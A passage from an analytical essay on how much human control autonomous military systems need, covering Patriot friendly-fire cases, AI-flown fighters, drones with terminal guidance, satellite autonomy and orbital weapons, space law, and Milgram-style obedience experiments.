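As with the white vans, real threats were so rare that even a tiny error rate meant a large share of the shots were mistakes. Automatic fire would have been much easier to justify in a war with few friendly aircraft and heavy missile attacks, and the panel accepted that such attacks would require an automatic design. The right level of human control over the same Patriot system therefore depends on how many friendly aircraft and enemy missiles are in the air.

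The Defense Science Board wanted more operator control, better identification equipment, better links between air-defence systems and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The corridors or a working identification system might have saved the Tornado, but operator control alone probably would not have, because the crew that shot it down could already choose whether to fire.

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force went much further and barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, there were no more missiles to shoot down. A strict approval rule can therefore leave people undefended against missiles.

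Training was the other weakness. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had concentrated on ballistic missiles for twelve years and lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that operational tests had already revealed the misclassification problem, but crew training did not include the warnings. The general who asked him to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

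The Army later added checks and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. In 2017 Hawley still thought the training was too short, and similar errors kept appearing in tests that departed from the script. He thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise such a system reliably, though he accepts near-autonomous operation against a mass missile attack.

People can also misread accurate information from a computer. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system had recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Neither a rule favouring human judgement nor one favouring the software would have worked in both this case and the Tornado's. In each case, the crew that fired needed a separate source of information that it trusted enough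 to hold fire.

CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, stresses that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways. But the Navy has had such accidents too. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in what Central Command called an apparent case of friendly fire (Fabey, *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*). Both aviators ejected safely.

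### AI pilots in air combat

A fight between aircraft endangers far fewer civilians than most uses of force. Airliners usually avoid airspace where fighters are in combat. Wreckage and stray missiles can hurt people below, but usually far fewer than a bomb on a street would. An enemy fighter is a military objective whatever its pilot intends, and surrender is rarely an issue while the aircraft is flying. If the pilot bails out, Additional Protocol I forbids attacking them during the descent.

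Most of the public evidence on AI pilots comes from the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began with simulations. In 2020 a program from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated fights. The contest overstated the software's ability because the software received exact information about its opponent's position, which a real aircraft would have to gather with imperfect sensors.

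AI software first flew the X-62A in December 2022. Over 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code. In September 2023, the X-62A flew dogfights against a crewed F-16, including head-on passes within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. DARPA did not announce who won. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off, but DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights.

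Neither aircraft fired a real weapon, and the AI did not have to work out whether the other aircraft was an enemy. The flights are good evidence that software can manoeuvre close to another aircraft while keeping to safety rules, but they provide very little evidence about whether it should choose whom to shoot.

At those speeds, a person could not approve each burst of gunfire. If the gap is 2,000 feet, or 610 metres, and closes at 1,200 miles per hour, or 536 metres per second, the aircraft meet in

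$$\frac{610}{536} \approx 1.1\ \text{s}$$

In air combat, a pilot could identify and choose the opponent before the fight begins, then let the software decide when to fire, since timing depends on reflexes. This works as long as the software keeps track of the right aircraft. When several friendly and enemy aircraft cross paths, it might lose the approved target and pick up another, so the approval should lapse when the track breaks.

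The U.S. Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme is developing uncrewed jets to accompany crewed fighters. Its first two models, the YFQ-42A from General Atomics and the YFQ-44A from Anduril, flew in 2025. The AI is meant to fly the aircraft, hold formation and carry out tasks such as searching an area with its sensors. A pilot in a nearby fighter sets the tasks, and the Air Force has said that people will stay responsible for the use of weapons.

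That promise leaves open whether a pilot has to approve each shot. Frank Kendall, who was Air Force secretary until January 2025, argued in December 2023 that a force with a human in the loop would lose because people are much slower than machines. After riding in the X-62A in May 2024, he said there would be human oversight when such aircraft use weapons. The two statements are compatible if oversight means setting limits and supervising, but many listeners would probably take it to mean that a person approves each missile launch.

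Human approval is feasible when aircraft fight at long range. Two fighters 60 kilometres apart and closing at 600 metres per second have 100 seconds before they meet, though a missile arrives sooner. In an Australian test in December 2025, an uncrewed Boeing MQ-28 destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile after the crew of an E-7A surveillance aircraft authorised it to engage. The test is a useful precedent for keeping a human in the loop, although the controllers knew in advance what the target was and nobody tried to jam their link.

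Like a ground robot, an uncrewed jet can sometimes wait for a better identification and risk losing only a machine. But the jet is expensive and may be protecting a crewed fighter, so the commander cannot always let it wait.

### When the other aircraft is a friend

At long range, pilots identify an aircraft by its radar return, its behaviour and its reply to a coded query. A correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but no reply may mean that it is an enemy, a friend with a broken transponder or different codes, or a civilian. The Patriot crew that destroyed the Tornado treated the lack of a reply as confirmation of a threat, although it was consistent with all of these possibilities.

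Human pilots have recently made serious identification errors. In March 2026, during the American campaign against Iran, three American F-15Es came down over Kuwait. Central Command first said Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down during Iranian attacks with aircraft, missiles and drones (Ryan, *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*). A preliminary investigation suggested that the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles at them, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Zee News (*US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s, finds preliminary probe*). Congressional Research Service data also list the three as friendly-fire losses, according to Valduga (2026, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*). All six crew members survived.

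On 4 December an American F-16 went down off the coast of Oman. Unnamed people familiar with the initial review believe another American fighter hit it, according to *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026). Central Command was still investigating, and the pilot was in good condition.

If the early accounts are correct, a trained human was in the cockpit of the attacking aircraft in both cases. That is about as much human control over a shot as anyone proposes, and it evidently does not guarantee correct identification. An AI pilot using the same radar and coded query could probably make the same error, and could make it in every aircraft running the same software. Software that blocked firing near the known position of a friendly aircraft would help both human and AI pilots, provided that allies shared those positions.

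When no civilians are present, there is one less reason for close oversight, but the risk of killing one's own side remains. Forces have a strong interest in preventing that, so they may supervise air combat carefully even where the law and the public demand little. Civilians in a search area on the ground don't have an air force to complain on their behalf.

### Attack drones that finish the attack alone

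When an aircraft attacks a target on the ground, its altitude does not protect the people below. A drone circling over a parked lorry may have enough fuel to watch it for hours, so its operator often has more time to decide than any missile-defence crew. The usual reason to automate the attack is that the radio link to the operator can fail.

Ukraine and Russia both use large numbers of small attack drones that a pilot steers by live video. Jammers near the target can cut the link, and hills and buildings may also block the signal as the drone descends. The pilot then loses control in the last few hundred metres, when the drone most needs to be steered.

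Terminal guidance solves this with a small computer and the drone's camera. The pilot finds a target on the video and marks it. The software stores the marked patch of the image, finds it in each later frame, and steers the drone to keep it in the centre of the view. If the link fails after that, the drone continues to the target without the pilot.

This is much narrower autonomy than letting a drone search an area and choose something to attack. A person has chosen the individual target, as with many guided missiles that armies already use. But after the link breaks, nobody can cancel the attack. A drone flying at 25 metres per second covers the last 500 metres in

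$$\frac{500}{25} = 20\ \text{s}$$

In those 20 seconds a bus may pull up beside the target, or someone may climb out with his hands raised. The software may also switch to a similar-looking vehicle nearby. The risk is greater when the pilot hands over from farther away, so a commander can limit it by allowing handovers only at short range, or by forbidding them near houses.

There are few published figures on how common this is, and they are getting old. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in March 2025 that about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought in 2024, or roughly 0.5 percent, were AI-enhanced. The share has probably risen since, because companies have begun delivering guidance modules by the tens of thousands, but deliveries do not show how often pilots switch the feature on.

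Bondar also reported that autonomous navigation in the final approach raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. These are broad estimates from people who make and use the drones, so they should be treated with some caution. They measure how often a drone reached the target its pilot had marked. Nobody has published comparable figures on how often the marked target was lawful.

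Better guidance makes a drone more likely to hit the vehicle the pilot marked, even if the pilot marked the wrong one. Suppose pilots mark the wrong vehicle in 5 of every 100 attacks. With a 15 percent hit rate, fewer than one of those five drones hits the wrong vehicle on average. With a 75 percent hit rate, nearly four do. The share of hits that are wrong stays at 5 percent, and the army needs fewer drones to destroy the same number of real targets, so better guidance is not worse for civilians overall. But more of the pilots' mistakes end in an explosion, so marking the right target becomes more important.

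Some drones may also mark targets themselves. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, note that the Russian Lancet reportedly has AI-based autonomous targeting, and that such a weapon may switch between human-authorised and AI-executed modes during a mission. Calling the weapon "human in the loop" would then be accurate for only part of the flight.

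One concern is that image recognition can fail in unfamiliar surroundings, for example when a program trained on vehicles in forests has to identify vehicles in a desert. The consequences depend on whether a person or the software chooses the target. If a pilot has already marked a tank, poor recognition will usually make the drone miss, but software searching for a tank on its own may choose a tractor instead.

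An army can deal with jamming without accepting either kind of autonomy. Both sides also fly drones that unspool a fibre-optic cable behind them, which radio jamming cannot affect, so the pilot can watch and turn the drone away until the last moment. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag on trees. An army could also program a drone to return or crash in an empty field if it loses contact before anyone has marked a target. European Security & Defence suggests a broader version, in which a system acts alone in certain situations but rejoins the human chain of command when required. A drone within a jammer's range may not be able to rejoin it, so the army has to decide before take-off what the drone will do in that case.

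### The same aircraft with a different target

Ukraine also uses small interceptor drones, some with automatic guidance for the final approach, against Gerans. The software does nearly the same job as in a drone that attacks vehicles, but a Geran has nobody aboard, so very little is lost if the interceptor locks onto the wrong one. A commander could reasonably let the software choose among everything that looks like a Geran in an area closed to other aircraft, but forbid it to choose among cars on a road.

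A Collaborative Combat Aircraft could face all these situations in one flight. It might shoot down a cruise missile over the sea, fire at an approaching fighter that could be an ally with a faulty transponder, and then bomb a lorry beside a market. A rule letting it fire without human approval "in the air" would cover all three attacks, because the aircraft would be airborne throughout. Only the cruise missile is certain to have nobody aboard, and it is also the target most likely to arrive before a person can approve a shot.

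## Space operations: few people in orbit, broken links and wide consequences

An AI error in orbit would rarely kill anyone there. Usually only about ten people are in orbit, nearly all of them on the International Space Station and China's Tiangong station, while some 16,000 working satellites carry nobody. If software needs little supervision to shoot down a cruise missile because nobody is aboard, the case for light supervision looks even stronger for satellites.

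Operators are also often out of contact with their satellites. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes, and a ground station may be able to communicate with it for only ten of those minutes. Relay satellites and extra stations fill many of the gaps, but an enemy can jam the links or attack the stations. The Ukrainian telecoms site Mediasat cites this as a reason military satellites will increasingly have to work without contact with the ground.

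Many satellites already do some of this, and few people object.

### Collision avoidance

SpaceX's Starlink network provides internet access through more than 10,000 satellites, which steer themselves away from debris and other satellites. SpaceX (2026) reported to the US Federal Communications Commission that they made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026. They made 148,696 in the previous six months, according to Infobae's *Así esquiva Starlink la basura espacial* (2026). That makes about 356,000 in a year, or nearly one a week for each satellite (Pultarova, 2026, *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*).

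At the latest rate, the Starlink fleet makes one collision-avoidance maneuver every 76 seconds. One person could just about approve them all, but only by pressing a button in time, as a C-RAM operator does to approve a shot.

A Starlink satellite moves when the estimated chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million. SpaceX says the industry standard is 1 in 10,000. The satellites don't wait for the other object's operator to respond.

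Almost all of these manoeuvres are unnecessary. At the threshold, satellites would have to manoeuvre about 3.3 million times to prevent one collision. That false-alarm rate would be appalling at a checkpoint, but here a false alarm uses only a little fuel.

The formula for the white van explains why the threshold can be so low. If a dodge removes the risk, a threshold of 3 in 10 million makes sense when a collision costs about 3.3 million times as much as a dodge. If a collision cost a billion dollars, a dodge would have to cost about $300. The satellite can act on extremely weak evidence because moving aside harms nobody, but the same evidence would be far too weak to justify shooting at the other object.

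People still exercise control, mostly in advance. They choose the threshold, and SpaceX agrees with some other operators on which satellite moves and when. The operator of a satellite passing through Starlink's orbits is responsible for avoiding a collision while the encounter is still far off, and the Starlink satellite takes over shortly before the closest approach. This leaves the Starlink satellite time to dodge if the other operator fails to act.

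Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, expects a collision involving a working Starlink satellite anyway. He told Space.com, in remarks that Infobae relays, that each manoeuvre reduces the risk to about one in a million, which becomes significant after a million manoeuvres. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one collision is then

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

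SpaceX's own projections suggest that Starlink could reach a million manoeuvres in total by June 2027 and exceed a million every year from 2030.

Having a person check each manoeuvre would do little to reduce the remaining risk, which comes largely from uncertainty about where objects are. SpaceX complains that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither predicted positions nor contact details, and that some published predictions describe physically implausible orbits. Better data would help the software more than a supervisor looking at the same bad data would.

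### A neural network at the controls

In July 2026 the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2026) announced a test in which a neural network controlled the orientation of a CubeSat, a small satellite. Engineers trained the network by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, then uploaded it to the satellite. Within a single orbit and without human intervention, the network pointed the spacecraft where the mission required while avoiding hazardous conditions.

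The flight that AFRL presented as a pivotal shift had a precedent. Space Daily had already reported that a team in Würzburg, Germany, had used a neural network to control the orientation of a satellite called InnoCube.

Because a neural network's behaviour comes from its training, it is harder to inspect than Starlink's threshold, which is a rule anyone can read. According to *Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space* (2025), a paper on an AFRL research programme, people in the space community distrust such software partly because it is opaque and brittle, and because operators may be unable to direct it. The programme's answer is run-time assurance, in which separate software monitors the controller and steps in when the satellite nears a limit engineers have set.

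AFRL flew guardrails of this kind on the CubeSat, together with a watchdog that detects situations the network was not tested in. Both ran in "shadow mode", so engineers could see how the safeguards would have responded while the network kept control. The flight is therefore good evidence that a neural network can point a satellite, but weaker evidence that the safeguards can take over when the network fails.

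Pointing a satellite that carries a camera harms nobody, but pointing one that carries a jammer or a laser is most of what it takes to aim a weapon.

### What the Pentagon has disclosed about weapons in orbit

On 14 September 2026, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said the U.S. Space Force has "on-orbit space control weapons". Albon (2026), in *Meink Reveals Space Force Has On-Orbit Space Control Weapons*, calls this the Pentagon's most direct acknowledgement so far that it operates offensive capabilities in space. Meink later said the disclosure was intentional.

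The next day General Douglas Schiess, the head of the Space Force, said that its members operate orbital weapons that can defend American forces against "space-enabled attacks". These include attacks in which an enemy uses satellites to find or track its targets. Schiess did not say what kind of weapons they are, how many there are, or exactly what they do (Dinner, 2026, *US Space Force says it operates weapons in orbit*).

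Schiess also told a story about a Specialist Gray, who stayed at her console while missiles targeted her site. She "locked onto the target" and "waged electromagnetic warfare" until her commander pulled her to safety. Dinner takes this as a clue that the orbital weapons may jam signals, but Gray could have been operating a jammer on the ground. In the story a person was at the controls, but it is unclear whether software had proposed the target.

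In their reported remarks, neither man said whether a person must approve each use of the weapons, who can cancel an attack, or what a weapon does if it loses contact with the ground. Their descriptions would fit both a jammer that a crew switches on and off and a satellite that attacks by itself when something comes too close, and these would need very different oversight.

U.S. Space Command, which directs American military operations in space, had been a little more specific in August. According to Defense Daily's *SPACECOM Officials See Use For, And Threat From, Space Fires*, its deputy commander, Lieutenant General Rick Zellmann, divided "space fires" by direction. Forces on the ground can jam satellite communications, satellites can fight other satellites, and interceptors in orbit can attack missiles below. Other commands can use the ground-based jammers because they have to fit the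 jamming into their own operations, while Space Command keeps authority over the weapons in orbit. This arrangement clarifies who gives the order, but not how many of the decisions after it are automated.

Zellmann also said that his commander, General Stephen Whiting, would like some satellites to carry "active protection" to defend themselves "to a degree". Much depends on what that would include, because a satellite could protect itself by moving away, closing a shutter over its sensors, jamming the approaching object or shooting at it. Moving away differs little from what Starlink does every 76 seconds, while shooting is much closer to a tank's protection system that fires back at whoever launched the rocket.

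Whiting's priorities include better machine-to-machine links to support decisions and manage battles in space quickly. These links could get information to a person sooner, or remove the person from the exchange. He also complained that satellites have to ration the fuel they launch with, which discourages commanders from moving them. Spare fuel can give operators time to identify a suspicious spacecraft, because they can move their satellite away in the meantime. Without it, they may have to fight or accept the risk.

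### Seconds to stop a missile

President Trump ordered the missile-defence programme now called Golden Dome on 27 January 2025. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) explains that the order calls for interceptors in orbit that can hit a missile during its boost phase, the few minutes when its engines are burning. According to Rehnstrom's *Space Based Boost Phase Interception*, a missile is an attractive target in this phase because it gives off a lot of heat, follows a predictable path and has not yet released its warheads.

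The time left for a decision is

$$t_{\text{decide}} = t_{\text{burn}} - t_{\text{detect}} - t_{\text{flight}}$$

where $t_{\text{burn}}$ is how long the engines burn, $t_{\text{detect}}$ is how long the system needs before it can fire at all, and $t_{\text{flight}}$ is how long the interceptor takes to arrive. Defense One (2026) uses a burn time of three minutes. *The "Golden Dome"*, an abstract in the American Physical Society's meeting archive, estimates that a system probably could not fire until 45 seconds after ignition, even automatically. Suppose the nearest interceptor is 400 kilometres away and averages 4 kilometres per second, so that it needs 100 seconds. Then

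$$t_{\text{decide}} = 180 - 45 - 100 = 35\ \text{s}$$

According to the abstract, the system would usually need at least 30 seconds to establish that the rocket is an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) on an attack path. That leaves a person five seconds to check the conclusion and approve the shot. An enemy could remove even those five seconds by building missiles that burn for 140 seconds instead of 180, because this interceptor would then arrive too late even if launched at the first possible moment. Defense One notes that the United States and the Soviet Union both showed during the Cold War that they could shorten burn times.

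A government can buy more time to decide by putting more interceptors in orbit, so that one is always closer. The abstract calculates that a system allowing 30 seconds for assessment would need 4,000 interceptors to defend the continental United States against one solid-fuelled ICBM. Suppose that each interceptor covers a circle whose radius is the distance it can fly in the time left. The number needed then rises with the inverse square of that radius. Keeping the assumptions above gives these rough figures:

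| Time to assess and decide | Interceptor's reach | Interceptors needed per missile |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 420 km | 4,000 |
| 40 s | 380 km | About 4,900 |
| 60 s | 300 km | About 7,800 |
| 90 s | 180 km | About 21,800 |

Against a single missile, ten more seconds of decision time would require about 900 more interceptors, and another half-minute would nearly double the fleet. According to the abstract, defending against ten missiles launched together would require 40,000 interceptors, even with only 30 seconds for assessment. A programme short of money would therefore be under constant pressure to reduce the time for human review.

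One way around this is to launch the interceptor early and divert it if the rocket proves harmless. A person could then cancel the attack during the flight, if the link works and the government is willing to waste interceptors. The other way is to attack later, while the warheads are coasting through space. Defense One puts the time available then at perhaps 15 minutes, which is enough for a person to be useful. But the missile may have released its warheads and decoys by then, which would make the person's task harder.

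The case for fully automatic fire is that nobody is aboard an ICBM and failing to stop one could kill a million people. The same reasoning supports the tank's protection system, but harmless objects are much less likely to be mistaken for a rocket-propelled grenade than for an ICBM. More than 200 rockets a year put satellites into orbit, and some rockets carry astronauts, while no country has ever launched an ICBM at another. As with Patriot, then, nearly every object that looks like a target would be something else. Governments can announce space launches in advance and exclude them from targeting, but mistakenly shooting at an unannounced one could start the kind of war the system is meant to prevent.

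False alarms can come from the satellites themselves. In September 1983, Soviet warning satellites reported five American missiles, apparently because sunlight was reflecting off clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm. He reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radars had not confirmed these. Petrov had several minutes to use information that the satellite system lacked, whereas someone supervising boost-phase interceptors might have the same information but only five seconds to use it.

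Stein and colleagues think orbital interceptors are a poor choice regardless of how they are overseen, because they would be expensive, easy to circumvent and likely to provoke destabilising responses. The arithmetic strengthens their case. If a government can afford the system only by letting it attack without human review, that is a reason to doubt that it should build the system.

### Hours or days to watch a satellite

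A satellite approaching another usually leaves much more time. Suppose that a visitor appears 100 kilometres away and closes at 1 metre per second, and that the owner wants to respond before it comes within 1 kilometre. The time-budget formula gives

$$T_{\text{budget}} = \frac{100{,}000 - 1{,}000}{1} = 99{,}000\ \text{s} \approx 27.5\ \text{hours}$$

The satellite circles the Earth about 18 times in that period. Even if its operators can contact it only once per orbit, they have 18 chances to look at the data and send instructions. They can also phone the other government or send a spacecraft to take a closer look. In the Victus Haze mission in June 2026, Rocket Lab launched an interceptor spacecraft within 17 hours of notice from the Space Force.

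An enemy could shorten the time available to respond by parking a satellite nearby and having it appear harmless for weeks. At 10 metres per second, a satellite 1 kilometre away arrives in 100 seconds, which may fall between two contacts with the ground. Commanders would therefore have to decide during the slow approach what their own satellite may do if the other one suddenly accelerates. Letting it move away by itself seems reasonable. Letting it shoot would leave the assessment of the other operator's intentions entirely to software, although people had more than a day to consider them.

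Other attacks leave no time for a person to respond. A laser beam crosses 100 kilometres in a third of a millisecond, so only an automatic shutter could protect a camera. The shutter needs no human approval to close, because closing it by mistake loses only a few pictures. Retaliation can wait until people have established whose laser it was.

### Debris and lost services

Destroying a satellite can endanger people even when no one is aboard it. In November 2021 Russia hit one of its own satellites with a missile and created more than 1,500 pieces of debris. The seven people on the International Space Station, two of them Russian, had to shelter in their spacecraft. China, India and the United States have also tested weapons that destroy satellites by impact, according to The Space Review.

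Nobody can recall the debris from a destroyed satellite the way an army can stop a bombardment. Fragments in low orbits may fall back within a few years, while those in higher orbits can stay for centuries and hit satellites belonging to countries that had no part in the war. Debris also adds to the work of collision-avoidance software, because each new fragment could cross the paths of many satellites. Each time a satellite moves to avoid one, some of the small collision risk that worries Lewis remains. A weapon that breaks up its target should therefore require a deliberate human decision, whereas one that jams a signal can stop within moments if it turns out to be aimed at the wrong satellite.

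Even jamming can do serious harm on the ground. Ships and airliners navigate by satellite, and banks, phone networks and power grids use satellite signals to keep time. Many satellites serve both soldiers and civilians. A communications network that controls armed robots in Ukraine may also carry ambulance calls, so shutting it down could kill patients. The people deciding on an attack probably give less weight to distant deaths they never see, which is a reason to have someone estimate those deaths beforehand.

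The way forces plan to attack large networks makes this worse. Zellmann told the August symposium that no enemy would try to shoot down 10,000 satellites individually, according to Defense Daily. It would look for a "one-to-many solution", such as a cyberattack or strikes on the few ground stations that serve them all. An attack that disables a whole network for its military users will often disable it for civilians too. Software searching for the most efficient target would tend to choose those shared points unless someone had programmed it to account for harm to civilians.

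### Misreading an approach

A satellite makes much the same movements whether it is approaching another to inspect it or to damage it. Aviation Week's *True Anomaly Eyes Next Trials After Jackal’s Victus Haze Outing* (2026) reports that during Victus Haze, a spacecraft called Jackal manoeuvred near another craft in the exercise and photographed it. If the other craft had been a Chinese satellite, its owners might reasonably have wondered whether Jackal was there only to take photographs. U.S. Space Command has since held its first live exercise in which spacecraft manoeuvred through simulated contested conditions, according to *US military practices orbital dogfighting in 1st-ever 'live fly' exercise in space* (Tingley, 2026). More manoeuvring of this kind will give both sides more opportunities to misread each other's intentions.

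Automation on both sides could turn a misunderstanding into a fight. Suppose one satellite moves to avoid debris and comes closer to another. The second treats this as a deliberate approach and starts jamming, which the first is programmed to treat as the start of an attack. Each machine has followed its instructions, and the governments may learn of the exchange only at the next ground contact. Armed robots on the ground could get into a similar exchange, but soldiers nearby might notice that nobody was attacking. In orbit, the only evidence may be the machines' own records.

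The most dangerous satellites to attack are those that warn of nuclear launches by detecting the heat of missile engines. If one stops working, its owner may suspect that an enemy has blinded it to hide a nuclear strike. American warning satellites also detect shorter-range missiles, so an enemy in a conventional war might attack them only to get those missiles past Patriot batteries. The Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review listed attacks on warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that could lead the United States to consider a nuclear response.

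Targeting software that ranked satellites by military usefulness might put a warning satellite near the top, because losing it would badly hurt the enemy. People should exclude such satellites from automated target lists in advance and leave any decision to attack one to a head of government. If a warning satellite goes silent, its owners should also hold off responding until people have had time to find the cause, which could be a faulty part or a piece of debris.

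### What space law adds

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, but not jammers, lasers or conventional interceptors. It also makes each government responsible for its companies' activities in space and requires "continuing supervision" of them. The United States is therefore internationally responsible for Starlink, including the manoeuvres that no person approved. The supervision requirement applies to the company's activities as a whole, so it does not oblige anyone to watch every satellite.

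The treaty also requires governments to consult others before an activity they have reason to believe could cause harmful interference. A government can do this before it stations an armed satellite near someone else's, but not during an encounter that software handles between two ground contacts. Letting satellites respond on their own therefore makes the earlier consultation more important.

Under the 1972 Liability Convention, if a satellite falls on a house or hits an aircraft in flight, the state that launched it must pay even if nobody was at fault. The Soviet Union agreed in 1981 to pay Canada C$3 million after a nuclear-powered satellite scattered radioactive debris there. But if one satellite damages another in orbit, the launching state pays only if it or people for whom it is responsible were at fault.

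This could become a problem as satellites make more decisions. If a person steers a satellite into another, investigators can ask whether that person was careless, but if a neural network does it, the victim has to find fault with whoever trained, tested or supervised the network, probably using records that the other government holds. Removing people from the decision could make compensation harder to get, unless governments require operators to record who set the satellite's limits and why. The convention also covers only injury and damaged property, so an airline that lost its navigation signal would probably get nothing.

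*The Woomera Manual on the International Law of Military Space Operations* (2024), edited by Jack Beard and Dale Stephens with David Koplow, is the fullest attempt to set out how existing law applies to armed forces in space. None of its 48 rule titles mentions autonomy or AI. According to the University of Adelaide's *Drafting The Woomera Manual*, the experts involved aimed to state the law as it is, without proposing changes or speaking for governments, so a new standard of human control for space would have been outside that aim.

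Its rules on verifying targets, cancelling attacks and taking constant care to spare civilians are similar to those in Additional Protocol I and are still relevant to autonomous weapons. Beard and colleagues accept that a satellite serving both soldiers and civilians can sometimes be a lawful target, but the attacker still has to weigh the civilian harm. If an interceptor loses contact after launch, the duty to cancel is hard to meet unless the interceptor can recognise a mistake and turn away by itself.

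A state may use force in self-defence against an armed attack, but lawyers have not settled which kinds of interference with a satellite count as one. The Lieber Institute's *The Woomera Manual and Military Space Activities and Operations* lists whether jamming can be an unlawful use of force among the questions the project examined, and Beard and colleagues leave much temporary disruption in a grey area. Better software would not solve this problem. An engineer can program a satellite to detect jamming and measure its strength, but a satellite that fired back automatically would be applying a legal threshold that governments have not agreed on.

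## How distance and vividness affect judgement about killing

The operator of an armed robot may see the person it shoots, but an officer who jams the wrong satellite won't see the patient whose ambulance call fails as a result. Many writers on remote weapons call this difference "distance" and worry that distance makes killing too easy, but the word covers at least three things.

Operator distance is how far the person who decides is from the violence, both physically and perceptually. Functional distance is the number of steps between what the AI does and the harm. Software that fires a gun is one step from the death, while software that ranks suspects is several steps away if an analyst passes a name to a commander, who then sends a pilot. Vividness is how concretely and emotionally the harm comes across, and it can affect people other than the operator, such as a voter who watches a clip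 a week later.

A drone crew in Nevada may watch a man in Afghanistan for hours as he eats, talks to a neighbour and plays with his children, and then see what the missile does to him. An artillery crew 20 kilometres from the same man fires at a set of coordinates and sees nothing. The drone crew is hundreds of times farther away but has a much more vivid view. Some typical cases look like this:

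| Who is at the controls | How far from the harm | What the software does | What the person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone crew on another continent | Thousands of kilometres | Keeps the camera on the target, and the crew fires | Hours of live video |
| Artillery crew | About 20 km | Suggests a target to an officer, who sends coordinates | Nothing |
| Tank crew with active protection | A few metres | Fires by itself | A flash |
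| Crew jamming a satellite | Hundreds of kilometres or more | Proposes a signal to jam | A line on a display |

The drone crew should find killing easier than the gunners do if physical distance matters more, and harder if seeing the target matters more. Nobody can ethically run an experiment in which people decide whether to kill someone, so psychologists have instead used fake electric shocks, hypothetical trolley problems and tasks involving insects.

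### Milgram's shocks

In 1961 and 1962 Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, had an experimenter tell volunteers to give another person an electric shock for each wrong answer, raising the voltage every time. The shocks were fake and the victim was an actor. Milgram counted how many volunteers went all the way to 450 volts. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled 21 versions of the experiment with 740 volunteers. Four of the versions differed in how close the volunteer was to the victim:

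| Where the victim was | Volunteers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Next room, without crying out | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Next room, crying out | 25 of 40 (63%) |
| Same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Same room, with the volunteer holding the victim's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |

Screams through a wall made almost no difference, but sharing a room with the victim did.

A fifth version tested something closer to functional distance. The volunteer only read out the questions, while a companion, who posed as another volunteer but worked for Milgram, gave the shocks. Of 40 people, 37 (93 percent) carried on to the end, the highest rate of the 21 versions. The volunteer's position resembles that of an analyst who maintains a target list, yet none of the ten textbooks that Haslam and colleagues checked mentioned this version. The companion's willingness to press the switch may also have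 set an example, though in another version, where two companions urged the volunteer to continue, only 29 of 40 did.

These numbers are uncertain. Milgram ran the versions at different times with 20 or 40 people each, and with groups that small, the fall from 25 to 16 could conceivably be due to chance. Tape recordings show that the experimenter often departed from his script, and many volunteers seem to have suspected that the set-up was fake. The pooled analysis by Haslam and colleagues is stronger evidence, because closeness to the victim still reduced obedience after they allowed for the other differences between versions.

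Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb of SWPS University in Poland have since run a cleaner test, described in Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024). They randomly assigned 160 people to four room arrangements and, for ethical reasons, stopped at the tenth switch, marked 150 volts. When the victim was in the room, 57 of 80 people followed every instruction, compared with 70 of 80 when the victim was elsewhere. So Milgram's finding about closeness has replicated, at least for the first third of his voltage scale.

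They also varied whether the experimenter was in the room. When he was, 69 of 80 people obeyed fully, compared with 59 of 80 when he was not. (The two comparisons cover the same people, but the totals who obeyed are 127 and 128, so one of the four figures is probably off by one.) Obedience was highest when the experimenter was present and the victim was not. Remote weapon crews work in roughly these conditions, with supervisors in the room or on the line and the target far away. Putting another officer beside the operator could therefore make the operator less likely to refuse a bad order. That officer should help more if their job is to object. When Milgram used two experimenters and one told the volunteer to stop, only 4 of 20 went to 450 volts.

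These experiments measure whether people will hurt someone they know to be innocent because an authority tells them to. Soldiers more often have to work out whether someone is innocent, which the participants did not have to do.

### Trolleys and ladybirds

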